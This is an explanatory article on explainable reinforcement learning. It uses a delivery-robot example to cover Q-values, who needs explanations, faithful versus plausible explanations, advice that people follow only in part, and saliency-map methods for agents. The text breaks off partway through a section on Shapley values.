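# Explanations in Interactive Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning

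## What is a sequential decision, and who needs it explained?

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make an agent's choices understandable. An agent is a system that observes a situation, takes an action, sees the result and acts again. A program that plays a video game is an agent, and so is a language model that books a trip by calling one online service after another. Such decisions are sequential because each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses next. Much the same problem arises when a model only gives advice at each step and a person acts on it, such as a doctor adjusting a treatment from day to day. The reason for a good action often lies several steps ahead, which is one difference from a model that scores a list of options once and leaves the choice to a person.

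### A delivery robot on six squares

Researchers usually describe a sequential decision as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model from 1950s operations research. A small example shows its parts. A delivery robot on a grid of two rows and three columns has to carry a parcel from the bottom left square to the customer's door at the bottom right. The bottom middle square is wet. The robot can cross it and arrive in two moves, or go up, along the dry top row and down again, which takes four. It loses one point for each ordinary move, to account for time and battery, and gains ten for the move that reaches the door. Each time it enters the wet square, it has a one-in-five chance of falling, which loses it fifteen points and ends the trip.

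| Term | Meaning | Notation | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The description of the situation on which the next action depends | s | The robot's square, such as "start" |
| Action | Something the agent can do in a state | a | Up, down, left or right |
| Transition | The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | P(s, a, s′) | P(start, right, fallen) = 0.2 |
| Reward | The number the agent receives for one step | R(s, a, s′) | −1 for a move, +10 at the door, −15 for a fall |
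| Discount factor | The share of its worth that a reward keeps for each step of delay | γ | 0.9 |
| Return | The sum of rewards from now on, with later ones discounted | G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | 4.58 along the dry route |
| Policy | The rule that gives the action in every state | π(s) | π(start) = up |
| Q-value | The expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards | Q(s, a) = E[G], given s, a and then π | Q(start, up) = 4.58; Q(start, right) = 3.4 |

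The dry route brings the rewards −1, −1, −1 and +10, so its return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. The wet route returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 if the robot stays upright and −15 if it falls, so its average return is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−15) = 3.4. These averages are the Q-values of the two actions, so a policy that always picks the action with the highest Q-value sends the robot up. A policy may also give each action a probability, written π(a | s). "Markov" means that the state is assumed to contain everything about the past that matters for the future, so it makes no difference how the robot reached its square. Real agents often see only part of the state, for instance when a wet floor and a shiny one look the same on camera.

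Even in this toy case, the reason for the action has several parts. If the designer lowers the discount factor to 0.5, the ten points at the door lose most of their value over four moves, and the wet route scores higher (0.2 against −0.5), even though the floor is just as slippery. "Because the floor is wet" is a true answer to why the robot went round, but it leaves out the penalty for a fall and the weight the designer gave to future rewards.

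### Why a learned policy comes without reasons

The robot does not need to know any of these probabilities in advance. In reinforcement learning an agent finds a policy by trial and error. Q-learning, a classic method, keeps an estimate of the Q-value for every state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, "max" picks the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α scales the correction. Suppose all estimates start at zero and α is 0.5. The first time the robot steps down from the top right corner to the door, the estimate for that step rises from 0 to 5. The next time it enters that corner from the left, the estimate for that move becomes 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 5) = 1.75. Over many trips, the value of reaching the door spreads back to the estimates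 at the start, while occasional falls lower the estimate for moving right. The robot also has to sometimes try actions that look worse, or it would never discover that one of them is better.

After learning, the robot has only a list of numbers. The value of 3.4 for moving right combines the risk of a fall, the penalty for each move and the delay to the delivery, and the robot keeps no record of how much each contributed. Most real tasks have far too many states for such a list, so a neural network replaces it. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes two prominent designs. A Deep Q-Network takes in the state and outputs a Q-value for every action. Proximal Policy Optimization adjusts a network that outputs the probability of each action directly. In both, training changes the network's weights to improve its predictions or earn more reward.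 This training doesn't require the network to represent "wet floor" in one place or to give a reason for its action.

A language-model agent, which carries out a task by calling tools and reading the results, writes sentences about its work, but those sentences are further output of the same network and may not state what led to the action. Such an agent also has no list of Q-values to consult. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed language models in grid worlds described in text and had to estimate the action values from the agents' behaviour. They studied an agent's beliefs about the state separately from its action values and its preferences among actions, because agents can fail for different reasons that call for different explanations. A robot may step onto the wet square because it took the floor to be dry, or because it detected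 the water but gave too little weight to falling, and the two errors need different repairs.

### Who asks, and what they can do with the answer

Tomsett and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that the useful question about a system is to whom it is interpretable. At least four people may want an explanation of a sequential decision, and they differ mainly in what they can do next.

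Suppose first that the software only recommends routes and a human courier walks them. The courier is a user who can refuse the advice. An explanation has to help the courier decide on this one recommendation within seconds. It is most useful when it lets the courier use information the model lacks, for example that the floor has dried since the morning.

A supervisor watching twenty robots can stop them but does not choose their moves. That job requires some idea of what a robot will do in situations that have not come up yet. For a language-model agent, the supervisor's main evidence is the trace, which records the agent's steps, stated reasons and tool results. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) note in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* that traces are often too long and complex to inspect, particularly for people without technical training.

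The developer is looking for a fault and can change the agent. The reward may penalise falls too lightly, or the training may have included too few wet floors. Developers have so far been the best-served group. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of machine learning in general, found that engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of single predictions, which they used to audit models before release. Organisations rarely showed these explanations to end users. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) lists reasons why existing explanation methods for reinforcement learning serve end users badly, including mathematical or abstract formats that demand a lot of mental effort and a lack of explanations for the new situations that people meet in practice. Its own user study included only seven developers and seven users of their agents.

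People affected by the robot's actions, such as a customer whose parcel comes late or a passer-by who has to jump aside, also need explanations. They may never have chosen to deal with the robot and cannot switch it off, so an explanation matters chiefly as a ground for accepting or contesting what happened. EU law partly addresses this need. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point to the General Data Protection Regulation, whose recital 71 refers to a right to an explanation of an automated decision. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) finds that a common division into developers, users, deployers and affected parties fits the legal definitions in the AI Act fairly well.

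One explanation will rarely suit everyone. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that regulators and auditors need a degree of formality that may conflict with the simplicity that end users want. The full list of Q-values for the six squares is exact and complete, but the passer-by cannot use it.

The recipient may also be another learning agent, such as a second robot that has not yet encountered a wet floor. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out that the limits of human attention then matter much less. A proof that a decision is optimal, with gigabits of supporting detail, may be useful to a machine but useless to a person. The same book distinguishes explanations that a system gives to others from those it produces to guide its own search or learning.

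### One action or the whole policy

The courier asks about one action in one state, and the answer is a local explanation. The supervisor asks about the whole policy and needs a global explanation. For the robot at its starting square, a local explanation might be that moving right carries a one-in-five risk of a fall, which lowers the expected return to 3.4, compared with 4.58 for going up. A global explanation might be that, in a larger building, the same robot takes a detour of two moves to avoid a wet square but does not take a detour of four. A dry route of six moves would have a return of only 1.81. The courier could not have worked out the general rule from the single case, and a supervisor who has only the rule may miss the states in which the policy departs from it.

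In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) adds a target between single actions and whole policies, the particular sequence of actions an agent took. Saulières counted only 13 works that explain sequences, compared with 176 that explain policies and 90 that explain single actions. Saulières thinks this is probably because the field was influenced by research on classifiers, where explanations concern either one decision or the whole model.

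Explanations also differ in what they explain about the agent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates behaviour, outcomes and predictions. In the example, one can ask why the robot goes up (behaviour), why trips from the start earn 4.58 (outcome), or why the robot estimates that return at, say, 4.2 (prediction). A developer would want to find a gap between the return and the estimate.

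### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can satisfy its recipient and still be wrong about the agent. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Suppose the delivery robot steers by camera, and a yellow sign stood beside the wet floor on every training trip. The network may have learned to avoid yellow signs rather than wet floors. If so, "It went round because the floor was wet" would fit every recorded trip and most people would accept it, but it would be unfaithful. A supervisor who relied on it would wrongly expect the robot to avoid a wet floor that had no sign.

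Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. Methods that learn to write explanations from human-written examples run this risk by design, since they are trained to produce text that sounds like a human reason. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that such rationalizations may increase trust in an agent without being based on how it decides.

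Matching the agent's behaviour does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Many methods fit a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the actions of a neural network. A tree with the rule "if the floor is wet, go up" would match the robot's actions on every training trip and still give the wrong cause. A more direct test changes the input. In the usual version, described by Cheng and colleagues, researchers remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent does much worse. With the robot, they could remove the sign and leave the water. These tests are still proxies, because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the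 task and the model, so measuring faithfulness remains an open problem.

Vineis and colleagues use "faithful" in a weaker sense, for an explanation of a language-model agent that the trace supports. Their system splits the user's goal into requirements and records at each step whether the agent behaves as if a requirement were settled and whether the trace supports that. Such a record can reveal that an agent treated a hotel as booked although no tool had confirmed the booking. It does not explain why the network produced that step, which faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense requires.

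### A short history, told by its surveys

Artificial intelligence researchers were concerned with explanation long before deep learning, especially for expert systems, which were programs that drew conclusions from stored expert knowledge. Work on Markov decision processes followed, including a 2009 paper by Khan, Poupart and Black on minimal sufficient explanations. Milani and colleagues trace the recent surge of interest to an explainable AI project at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The project began with models that learn from labelled data and later included reinforcement learning.

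Puiutta and Veith knew of no earlier overview of the field when they published their survey in 2020. In 2026, Saulières could draw on twelve surveys and reviewed more than 250 papers. The surveys sort the methods differently. Puiutta and Veith borrowed their scheme from research on classifiers, sorting methods as local or global, and as built into the model (intrinsic) or added after training (post-hoc). Milani and colleagues sorted methods by the part of the agent they explain, which can be the features behind a single action, the training and decision process, or long-term behaviour. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used the agent model, the reward, the state and the task, while Krajna and colleagues proposed six aspects in *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022). Cheng and colleagues used four levels: feature, state, dataset and model.

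The disagreement extends beyond labels to the classification of individual methods. In 2021 Topin and colleagues published a method for training an agent whose policy is a decision tree. Milani and colleagues place it among methods that show the importance of features for single actions, Cheng and colleagues among model-level methods, and Saulières among explanations of policies. Puiutta and Veith classify reward decomposition, which splits the expected return into parts such as safety and speed, as a global method, while Saulières classifies it as a way of explaining single actions. Counts of local and global methods therefore depend a good deal on whose classification is used.

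In the first survey, published in 2020, Puiutta and Veith complained that the methods often neglected the human side and made little use of psychology or philosophy. Saulières found a similar gap in the latest survey six years later, when 55 of 238 papers in the field had tested their method in a user study. That survey's selection stops at 2024, before much of the work on language-model agents. Research on these agents resembles the wider field in 2020. Vineis and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they knew of no earlier framework for making these agents' decisions transparent to the people who use them.

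## What changes when a model acts instead of ranking options?

Suppose a courier company's software ranks twenty parcels by urgency and a dispatcher picks one. An explanation of the top score only has to describe the parcel, such as that it contains medicine the customer needs by noon. If the software also drives the van, that explanation omits how each delivery affects the next. Delivering the medicine first puts the van in another part of town for the second delivery, and the software may have chosen the order for that reason. Several common arrangements fall between these two cases, and they differ in what an explanation has to cover.

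### From a ranked list to an agent on its own

The smallest step away from ranking is a contextual bandit, a model that makes one choice at a time and learns from the result. In the version set out in *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations* (2021), a learner observes a context x, picks one of several options, or "arms", and receives a reward f(x, a). Its regret is the reward it missed by not picking the best arm:

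regret = max f(x, a′) − f(x, a)

Like the delivery robot in training, the learner sometimes has to try uncertain arms, because it sees the reward only for the arm it picked. In the standard model, its choice doesn't affect the next context, so it doesn't need to plan ahead.

Spotify has used a contextual bandit to choose explanations as well as music. Its home page arranges items on shelves, each with a reason for the recommendation. *Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018) presented Bart, a system that learns which items and reasons to show together. Spotify's patent document *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits* describes how Bart predicts satisfaction, such as the chance of a click, for any combination of item, explanation and context. This kind of reward favours explanations that people respond to, whether or not they give the reason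 that actually led to the choice, so it selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Step-by-step advice comes next on the scale, and the person can usually ignore it. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studies a stricter arrangement in which the person must choose from a short list of actions.

Agents that act for themselves also differ in how much they leave to people. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a newer scale with five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while a collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with it. A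 consultant gives feedback to an agent that takes the lead. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or before it does something consequential. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can still ask for approval before every action, so the same agent may need to give quite different explanations in two products. An approver needs enough background to judge one step in a plan they didn't make, whereas an observer needs to know whether to stop the whole run.

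| Arrangement | Who chooses | What the choice changes | What an explanation has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A person, from a scored list | Nothing that the model takes into account | Why this option scores above the others |
| Contextual bandit | The model, once per context | The model's later estimates | Also whether the choice was an experiment |
| Step-by-step advice | A person, after a recommendation | The next state, through the person's action | Also what the person has to do afterwards |
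| Agent acting alone | The model, at every step | The next state and the options left in it | Also which later consequences the action serves, and whether anyone can undo it |

### Two plans for one parcel

A small calculation shows why it matters who acts next. A courier has a parcel for someone who is out. Option A is to leave it with a neighbour, which earns 5 points and ends the job. Option B is to take it to the customer's office, which earns 1 point on arrival. The courier then has to pick one of several entrances. The right one leads to the customer and earns 10 points, and a wrong one earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. If p is the probability of picking the right entrance, the expected return of option B is

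1 + 0.9 × (10p + 0 × (1 − p)) = 1 + 9p

A delivery robot that knows the building always finds the right entrance (p = 1), so B is worth 10 to it and A is worth 5. A courier who finds the right entrance 30% of the time can expect only 3.7 from B and should choose A, the neighbour. The two options are equally good when 1 + 9p = 5, so p = 4/9, or about 44%.

Now suppose the robot's software advises the courier to go to the office, adding truthfully that this option has a Q-value of 10, against 5 for the neighbour. The explanation is faithful to the model but misleads the courier, because the value of 10 depends on the robot also picking the entrance. The courier needs to be told to use the north entrance at the office, or else leave the parcel with the neighbour. If this instruction raises the courier's success rate from 30% to 50%, the office becomes the better recommendation, with a value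 of 5.5.

People often copy a move from a chess engine and then cannot follow it up, as *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) points out. The paper tests engines in a team game where a coin flip before each move decides whether a strong engine or its weak partner plays. The partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players, set to roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess platform. One of the new engines looked two half-moves ahead and allowed for every combination of players who might make them. Its team won 66.5% of the points against a team led by Leela, a superhuman engine, although the same engine won only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. A team with Maia in both roles did badly, so the advantage did not come simply from being weaker.

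Hamade and colleagues call an action interpretable if a weaker player can find an effective way to follow it up. This definition is unusual because it involves no explanation, and the weaker players were programs rather than people. But it suits a game in which a good move may have no short explanation. It also suggests that an adviser can recommend something the person is able to finish, a remedy that explanation research tends to overlook.

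Sometimes the value of an action depends on a third party's response, such as whether someone contacted on a dating platform replies. In a study with 287 participants, summarised in ACM RecSys' *Paper Session 1*, explanations that covered both people did better than explanations that covered only the person receiving the recommendation, but only when accepting a recommendation had a significant cost. When accepting had almost no cost, they did worse.

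### Advice that people follow only in part

The courier in the example accepts the advice and then struggles with the second step, but many people don't accept the advice at all. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. However, their changes raised profits on products in the growth stage, for which the tool probably had little sales history.

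Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ask what an algorithm should recommend if it knows that people will follow it only some of the time. Their model has a baseline policy π_base, which is what the person did before, and a recommended policy π_alg. The adherence level θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the person follows the advice. What actually happens is a mixture:

π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

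In the simplest reading, the person follows the advice with probability θ at each step and falls back on habit otherwise. Suppose the courier habitually leaves parcels with the neighbour and, on the rare visits to the office, habitually uses a wrong entrance. If the software recommends the office and the north entrance, the expected return is

(1 − θ) × 5 + θ × (1 + 9θ) = 5 − 4θ + 9θ²

With full adherence this gives 10. At θ = 0.3 it gives 4.61, less than the 5 points the courier would have earned with no advice. The break-even point is again 4/9, below which the software should recommend the neighbour, even though the office is the best choice for anyone who carries out the whole plan.

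The paper's main negative result is that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any amount of loss, there is a decision problem in which partly following the optimal policy does worse than the old habit by at least that amount. The proof uses a problem with five states. The optimal policy leads through a state that the person normally avoids and handles badly by habit, such as a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. With a discount factor of 0.5, the habit alone returns 0.5 and the optimal policy returns 0.55, but a doctor who follows the optimal policy 90% of the time gets 0.455. As the discount factor approaches 1, the bad state lowers the return more and more, and the loss grows without limit.

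If θ and the baseline are known, an algorithm can build both into the transition probabilities and rewards, then solve the resulting Markov decision process with standard methods. Advice computed this way never does worse than the baseline, and its return never falls as adherence rises. The best advice stays the same over a range of θ and then switches, as it does at 4/9 for the courier.

How much this matters depends on the habit. In a simulated machine-repair problem where the operator's habit was never to repair anything, the standard optimal advice remained best as long as adherence was at least 0.88. Below that, it lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return. In a simplified treatment problem, the greatest loss was 6.52% when the habit was always to give a low dose, and close to zero when it was always to give a high dose.

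In this model, an explanation that makes people follow advice slightly more often can do harm, even though designers often hope for greater adherence. The courier's return falls from 5 to about 4.56 as θ rises from 0 to 2/9, and only then starts to recover. The worst explanation would persuade the courier to set out for the office but leave the choice of entrance to habit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet criticise earlier work on simple and interpretable advice for assuming that such advice leads to perfect adherence.

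They also note that when a doctor sees unrelated patients, partial adherence lowers the return but doesn't change the best recommendation, because each decision affects only the patient at hand.

The model treats θ as a given number and leaves out why people deviate. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it poorly represents a courier who ignores the advice because the north entrance is closed, since it treats the deviation as random. Newer work addresses some of these gaps. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces the single number with a probability for each action, given the recommendation and the context. For example, a driver given a target acceleration may follow it only roughly. Sun and Nayyar (2026), in *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents*, look for recommendations that people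 with their own goals would have reason to follow at every step. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) considers a person who also consults an AI assistant and combines the two opinions, and who may therefore have to weigh one explanation against another.

### Credit without an answer key

When an agent acts for itself, nobody has to persuade it to carry out the second step, but other difficulties remain. In the two-option example, option B is worth 10 points to the robot, but only 1 comes from going to the office. The other 9 come from the choice of entrance. B looks much worse than A if judged by immediate reward, so an explanation of the first action has to include the later rewards that the action makes possible. On a longer trip, the agent has to divide the 10 points at the end among dozens of moves, and it can only estimate each move's share. A faithful explanation will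 repeat any error in that estimate.

It is also hard to tell whether an action was right. A model that classifies X-rays learns from images with known diagnoses, so a researcher can check both its answer and its explanation against the diagnosis. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning has no such pairs of inputs and correct outputs. The right action depends on what the agent will do later. "Office" is right for the robot but wrong for the courier who finds the entrance 30% of the time. The log of a trip to the neighbour does not record what would have happened at the office, so explaining outcomes usually requires a simulator or a model of the environment. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* regards outcomes as perhaps the most distinctive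 thing to explain about reinforcement learning agents.

An agent's actions also determine which situations it meets. A ranking model's mistake on one parcel doesn't change which parcel it gets next, but an agent that misreads the destination of a trip will go on to book a train and a hotel for the wrong town. Each later step may have a sensible explanation given the one before, so an explanation of the last action is of little use for finding an early mistake. Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound in this way when no user intervenes. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without an error.

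### Experiments and actions that cannot be undone

An agent sometimes chooses an action to try it out rather than because it looks best in the situation. A common rule, called ε-greedy, picks a random option with a small probability ε and the option that looks best the rest of the time. According to *Bandits for Recommender Systems*, Spotify used this rule for its explained recommendations and limited the experiments to 100 items that another model had already judged relevant. The label on a shelf of recommendations may therefore describe the music accurately without giving the reason the listener sees it today. A faithful explanation would mention the experiment. Leaving it out hardly matters for a song, but a patient would want to know if their treatment was partly an experiment.

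The timing of an explanation matters most when an action is final. Leaving the parcel with the neighbour ends the job, so a later explanation can help settle a complaint but cannot change the delivery. Figures on how often agents take final actions are scarce. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public API. Only 0.8% of them appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and the data end in early 2026.

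At a rate of 0.8% per action, an agent taking 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action if such actions were spread evenly, which they surely are not. People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It would make sense to focus the user's attention on explanations of the few irreversible actions before the agent takes them, but the agent must first recognise which ones they are.

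### A ranking also changes the world

Ranking can have some of the same effects as acting. A ranking model changes nothing by itself, but people act on its rankings, and the results affect what the model later learns. If a music service ranks one genre highly, people play it more, and the next version of the model learns from those plays. McInerney and colleagues therefore treat filter bubbles, in which recommendations narrow around what someone has already chosen, as a problem of cause and effect.

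The person using the model also changes, because they learn from what it shows them. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) studies a system that recommends diagnostic tests for one patient after another. In the paper's model, the choices are linked even though the patients are unrelated, because the doctor learns how much a test result matters only by seeing it. If the system always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures, the doctor never learns what oxygen saturation reveals about pneumonia, and misjudges it whenever it affects a diagnosis indirectly. When test results are correlated, a fixed recommendation can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, which varies the tests at first and then keeps to one set.

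Even a weak correlation between tests can be enough to favour alternating between them. In the simplest case, two equally informative tests compete for one slot per patient, and the doctor initially gives no weight to either. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a doctor whose error halves each time a result appears, alternating is better once the correlation exceeds about 0.12. These are theorems and simulations about an idealised learner, and real doctors may learn differently. Still, they qualify the finding that partial adherence can be ignored when patients are unrelated, because that finding assumes the doctor doesn't change from one patient to the next.

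Rankings and actions differ mostly by degree in their effects, but more sharply in the reasons behind them. Putting a song first may change a listener's taste over a year. If a model learned only to predict clicks, it did not rank the song first because of that change, so a faithful explanation cannot give the change as the reason. An agent that learned to maximise listening over the year may have chosen the song for exactly that effect, and an explanation that mentioned only the listener's present taste would leave out the reason. A ranking model's scores contain no plan to explain, so understanding its long-run effects requires studying the model and its users together.

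## Which features of the situation made the agent act?

A delivery robot that steers by camera may go round a wet floor because of the water or because of the yellow sign beside it. Feature attribution is a family of methods for telling such cases apart. Each method scores every part of the input, such as a pixel, a chess piece or a sensor reading, for its influence on the agent's output. The methods define influence differently, so they can give the same feature very different scores for the same action.

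### How saliency maps work

For agents that see images, researchers usually show the scores as a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the input that most affect the output. One way to compute the map is to use the gradient of the network's output f(x) for the image x, whose components ∂f/∂xᵢ measure how fast the output changes as pixel i gets brighter. Gradients take little computation, but changing an image in the direction of its gradient tends to produce images that the game would never show. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to interpret and introduced a method based on perturbation, which alters part of the image and measures how much the output changes.

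They blurred a small patch around one point and compared the network's scores for each action before and after. Blurring the ball in the game Pong, for example, makes its position uncertain. A grey square would hide the ball too, but it would add edges that the network might react to. The saliency of the point (i, j) is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the current frame, I′ is the same frame blurred around (i, j), and π(I) is the list of scores that the network turns into action probabilities. The formula adds up the squared differences over all actions. Repeating this for one point in every 5×5 block of pixels gives the whole map.

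To check the method, Greydanus and colleagues planted a flaw in some agents. They trained these agents to copy an expert's moves and encoded the expert's next move in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. For control agents, those pixels held random values. Both groups scored at or above human level and seemed to play the same way, but the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints and which followed the game. This is another form of the yellow sign problem, and here the researchers could solve it with the maps, partly because they knew what to look for.

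### SARFA: features that matter for the chosen action

The blur method counts changes in every action, including those the agent did not take. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) show the effect of this in a chess position where the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but older methods mark it as important because removing it makes every move worse. They also mark a black pawn whose removal only makes a different bishop move more attractive.

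Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to filter out both. Let â be the chosen action, s the state and s′ the same state without the feature f. The method first turns the Q-values into shares and measures how much the share of the chosen action falls:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If removing the feature lowers all Q-values equally, as with the white queen, Δp is zero. Next, SARFA computes the shares again among the remaining actions only, written P_rem, and measures how much they shift:

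D = Σ P_rem(s′, a) ln [P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)]

K = 1 / (1 + D)

K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative shares and approaches 0 as those shares change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either of them is low:

S[f] = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In the six-square delivery example, the robot starts with a Q-value of 4.58 for going up and 3.4 for going right, so going up has a share of 0.76. If the floor were dry, going right would be worth 8 and the share of going up would fall to 0.03, so Δp is 0.73. There is only one other action, so K is 1 and the water's score is 0.85. An earlier method by Iyer and colleagues measures only the change in the chosen action's Q-value. It would give the water a score of zero because going up is worth 4.58 whether the floor is wet or dry.

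K is meant to penalise irrelevant features, but it can also penalise a feature that matters because it rules out an otherwise good action. Suppose the robot could also wait, with a Q-value of 2. Removing the water then makes going right far better than waiting, which raises D to 0.21. The water's score drops to 0.75, even though the water is still the whole reason for the detour.

Puri and colleagues name three further limits of SARFA. It only removes things, so it cannot show that an empty square mattered. Removing a piece may create a position that could never occur. It also tests features one at a time, so it misses how they work together.

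In 100 chess puzzles, SARFA's maps matched strong players' choices of important pieces better than the maps from two older methods did, and they also helped people solve puzzles. But agreement with experts tests only whether a map is plausible, because Stockfish could find the experts' move for reasons that no expert would give.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested how faithfully five methods, including SARFA, explain the agents. In one test they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, which should change a faithful map a great deal. When they randomised the output layer, the blur method's maps changed less than those of a simpler method that covers patches of the image. In another test they started from a fully hidden image and uncovered the highest-ranked pixels first, to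 see how quickly support for the agent's original action returned. The results depended considerably on whether they measured the value of the situation or the advantage of the action. A Q-value combines the two, so a map that shows clearly why a situation is promising can still be poor at showing why the agent chose a particular action.

### Testing the stories that people read into maps

Even if a saliency map marks the right pixels, someone still has to work out how the agent uses them. Greydanus and colleagues saw that, just before their Pong agent's winning shot, the map marked little except the agent's own paddle. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Changing the opponent would have been one way to do so.

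Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers often used saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour without testing the explanation by experiment. They started with 90 papers and collected 46 claims, from 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

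They then tested three explanations of this kind, maps based on gradients, blurring and the masking of whole objects. Blurring pixels produces images that the game cannot generate, so they changed the game itself, using a version of the Atari games in which researchers can move objects. They computed all three maps for each change.

The best-known claim based on saliency maps concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the maps highlight the area around it, which suggests that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should stay salient when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel's salience depended on its location. It became less salient on the left and more salient on the right, and moving the ball and paddle to the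 left as well did not restore the original pattern.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. One explanation was that the agent used the score to guide its route. To test this, the researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward, mostly because it died early, but the score stayed about as salient as before. Across the three kinds of saliency map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency never exceeded 0.29. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but they looked much the same whether it played well or badly.

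The last test concerned the enemies in Amidar. From watching the saliency maps, the researchers had hypothesized that enemies became more salient as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, however, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak at best, and moving the enemies closer or further away had no consistent effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues therefore call saliency maps exploratory, meaning that a map can suggest explanations that still need to be tested. Their evidence is limited to two games and one type of agent. In Breakout, they measured whether the map's bright area moved but not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in the usual place. But the result does refute the general claim that the bright area shows a learned concept of a tunnel.

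Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) turn this advice into a procedure in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency of whole objects, average it over a fixed set of 50 inputs and track the result through training. Because the inputs stay the same, any change must come from the network's weights. They then compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat the main results with other saliency methods and check them against the agents' behaviour. They found that some agents relied too heavily on a redundant sensory channel, which their scores alone did not reveal.

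### Sharing credit among features

Removing one feature at a time fails when two features can stand in for each other. Suppose the robot goes up if it sees either the water or the sign. Removing just one of them changes nothing, because the other is still there. Both features get a score of zero, although together they determine the action.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by considering every combination of features. It treats the features as players who produce a result together. Let v(C) be the result when only the features in the set C are known, and let n be the number of features. The credit for feature i is

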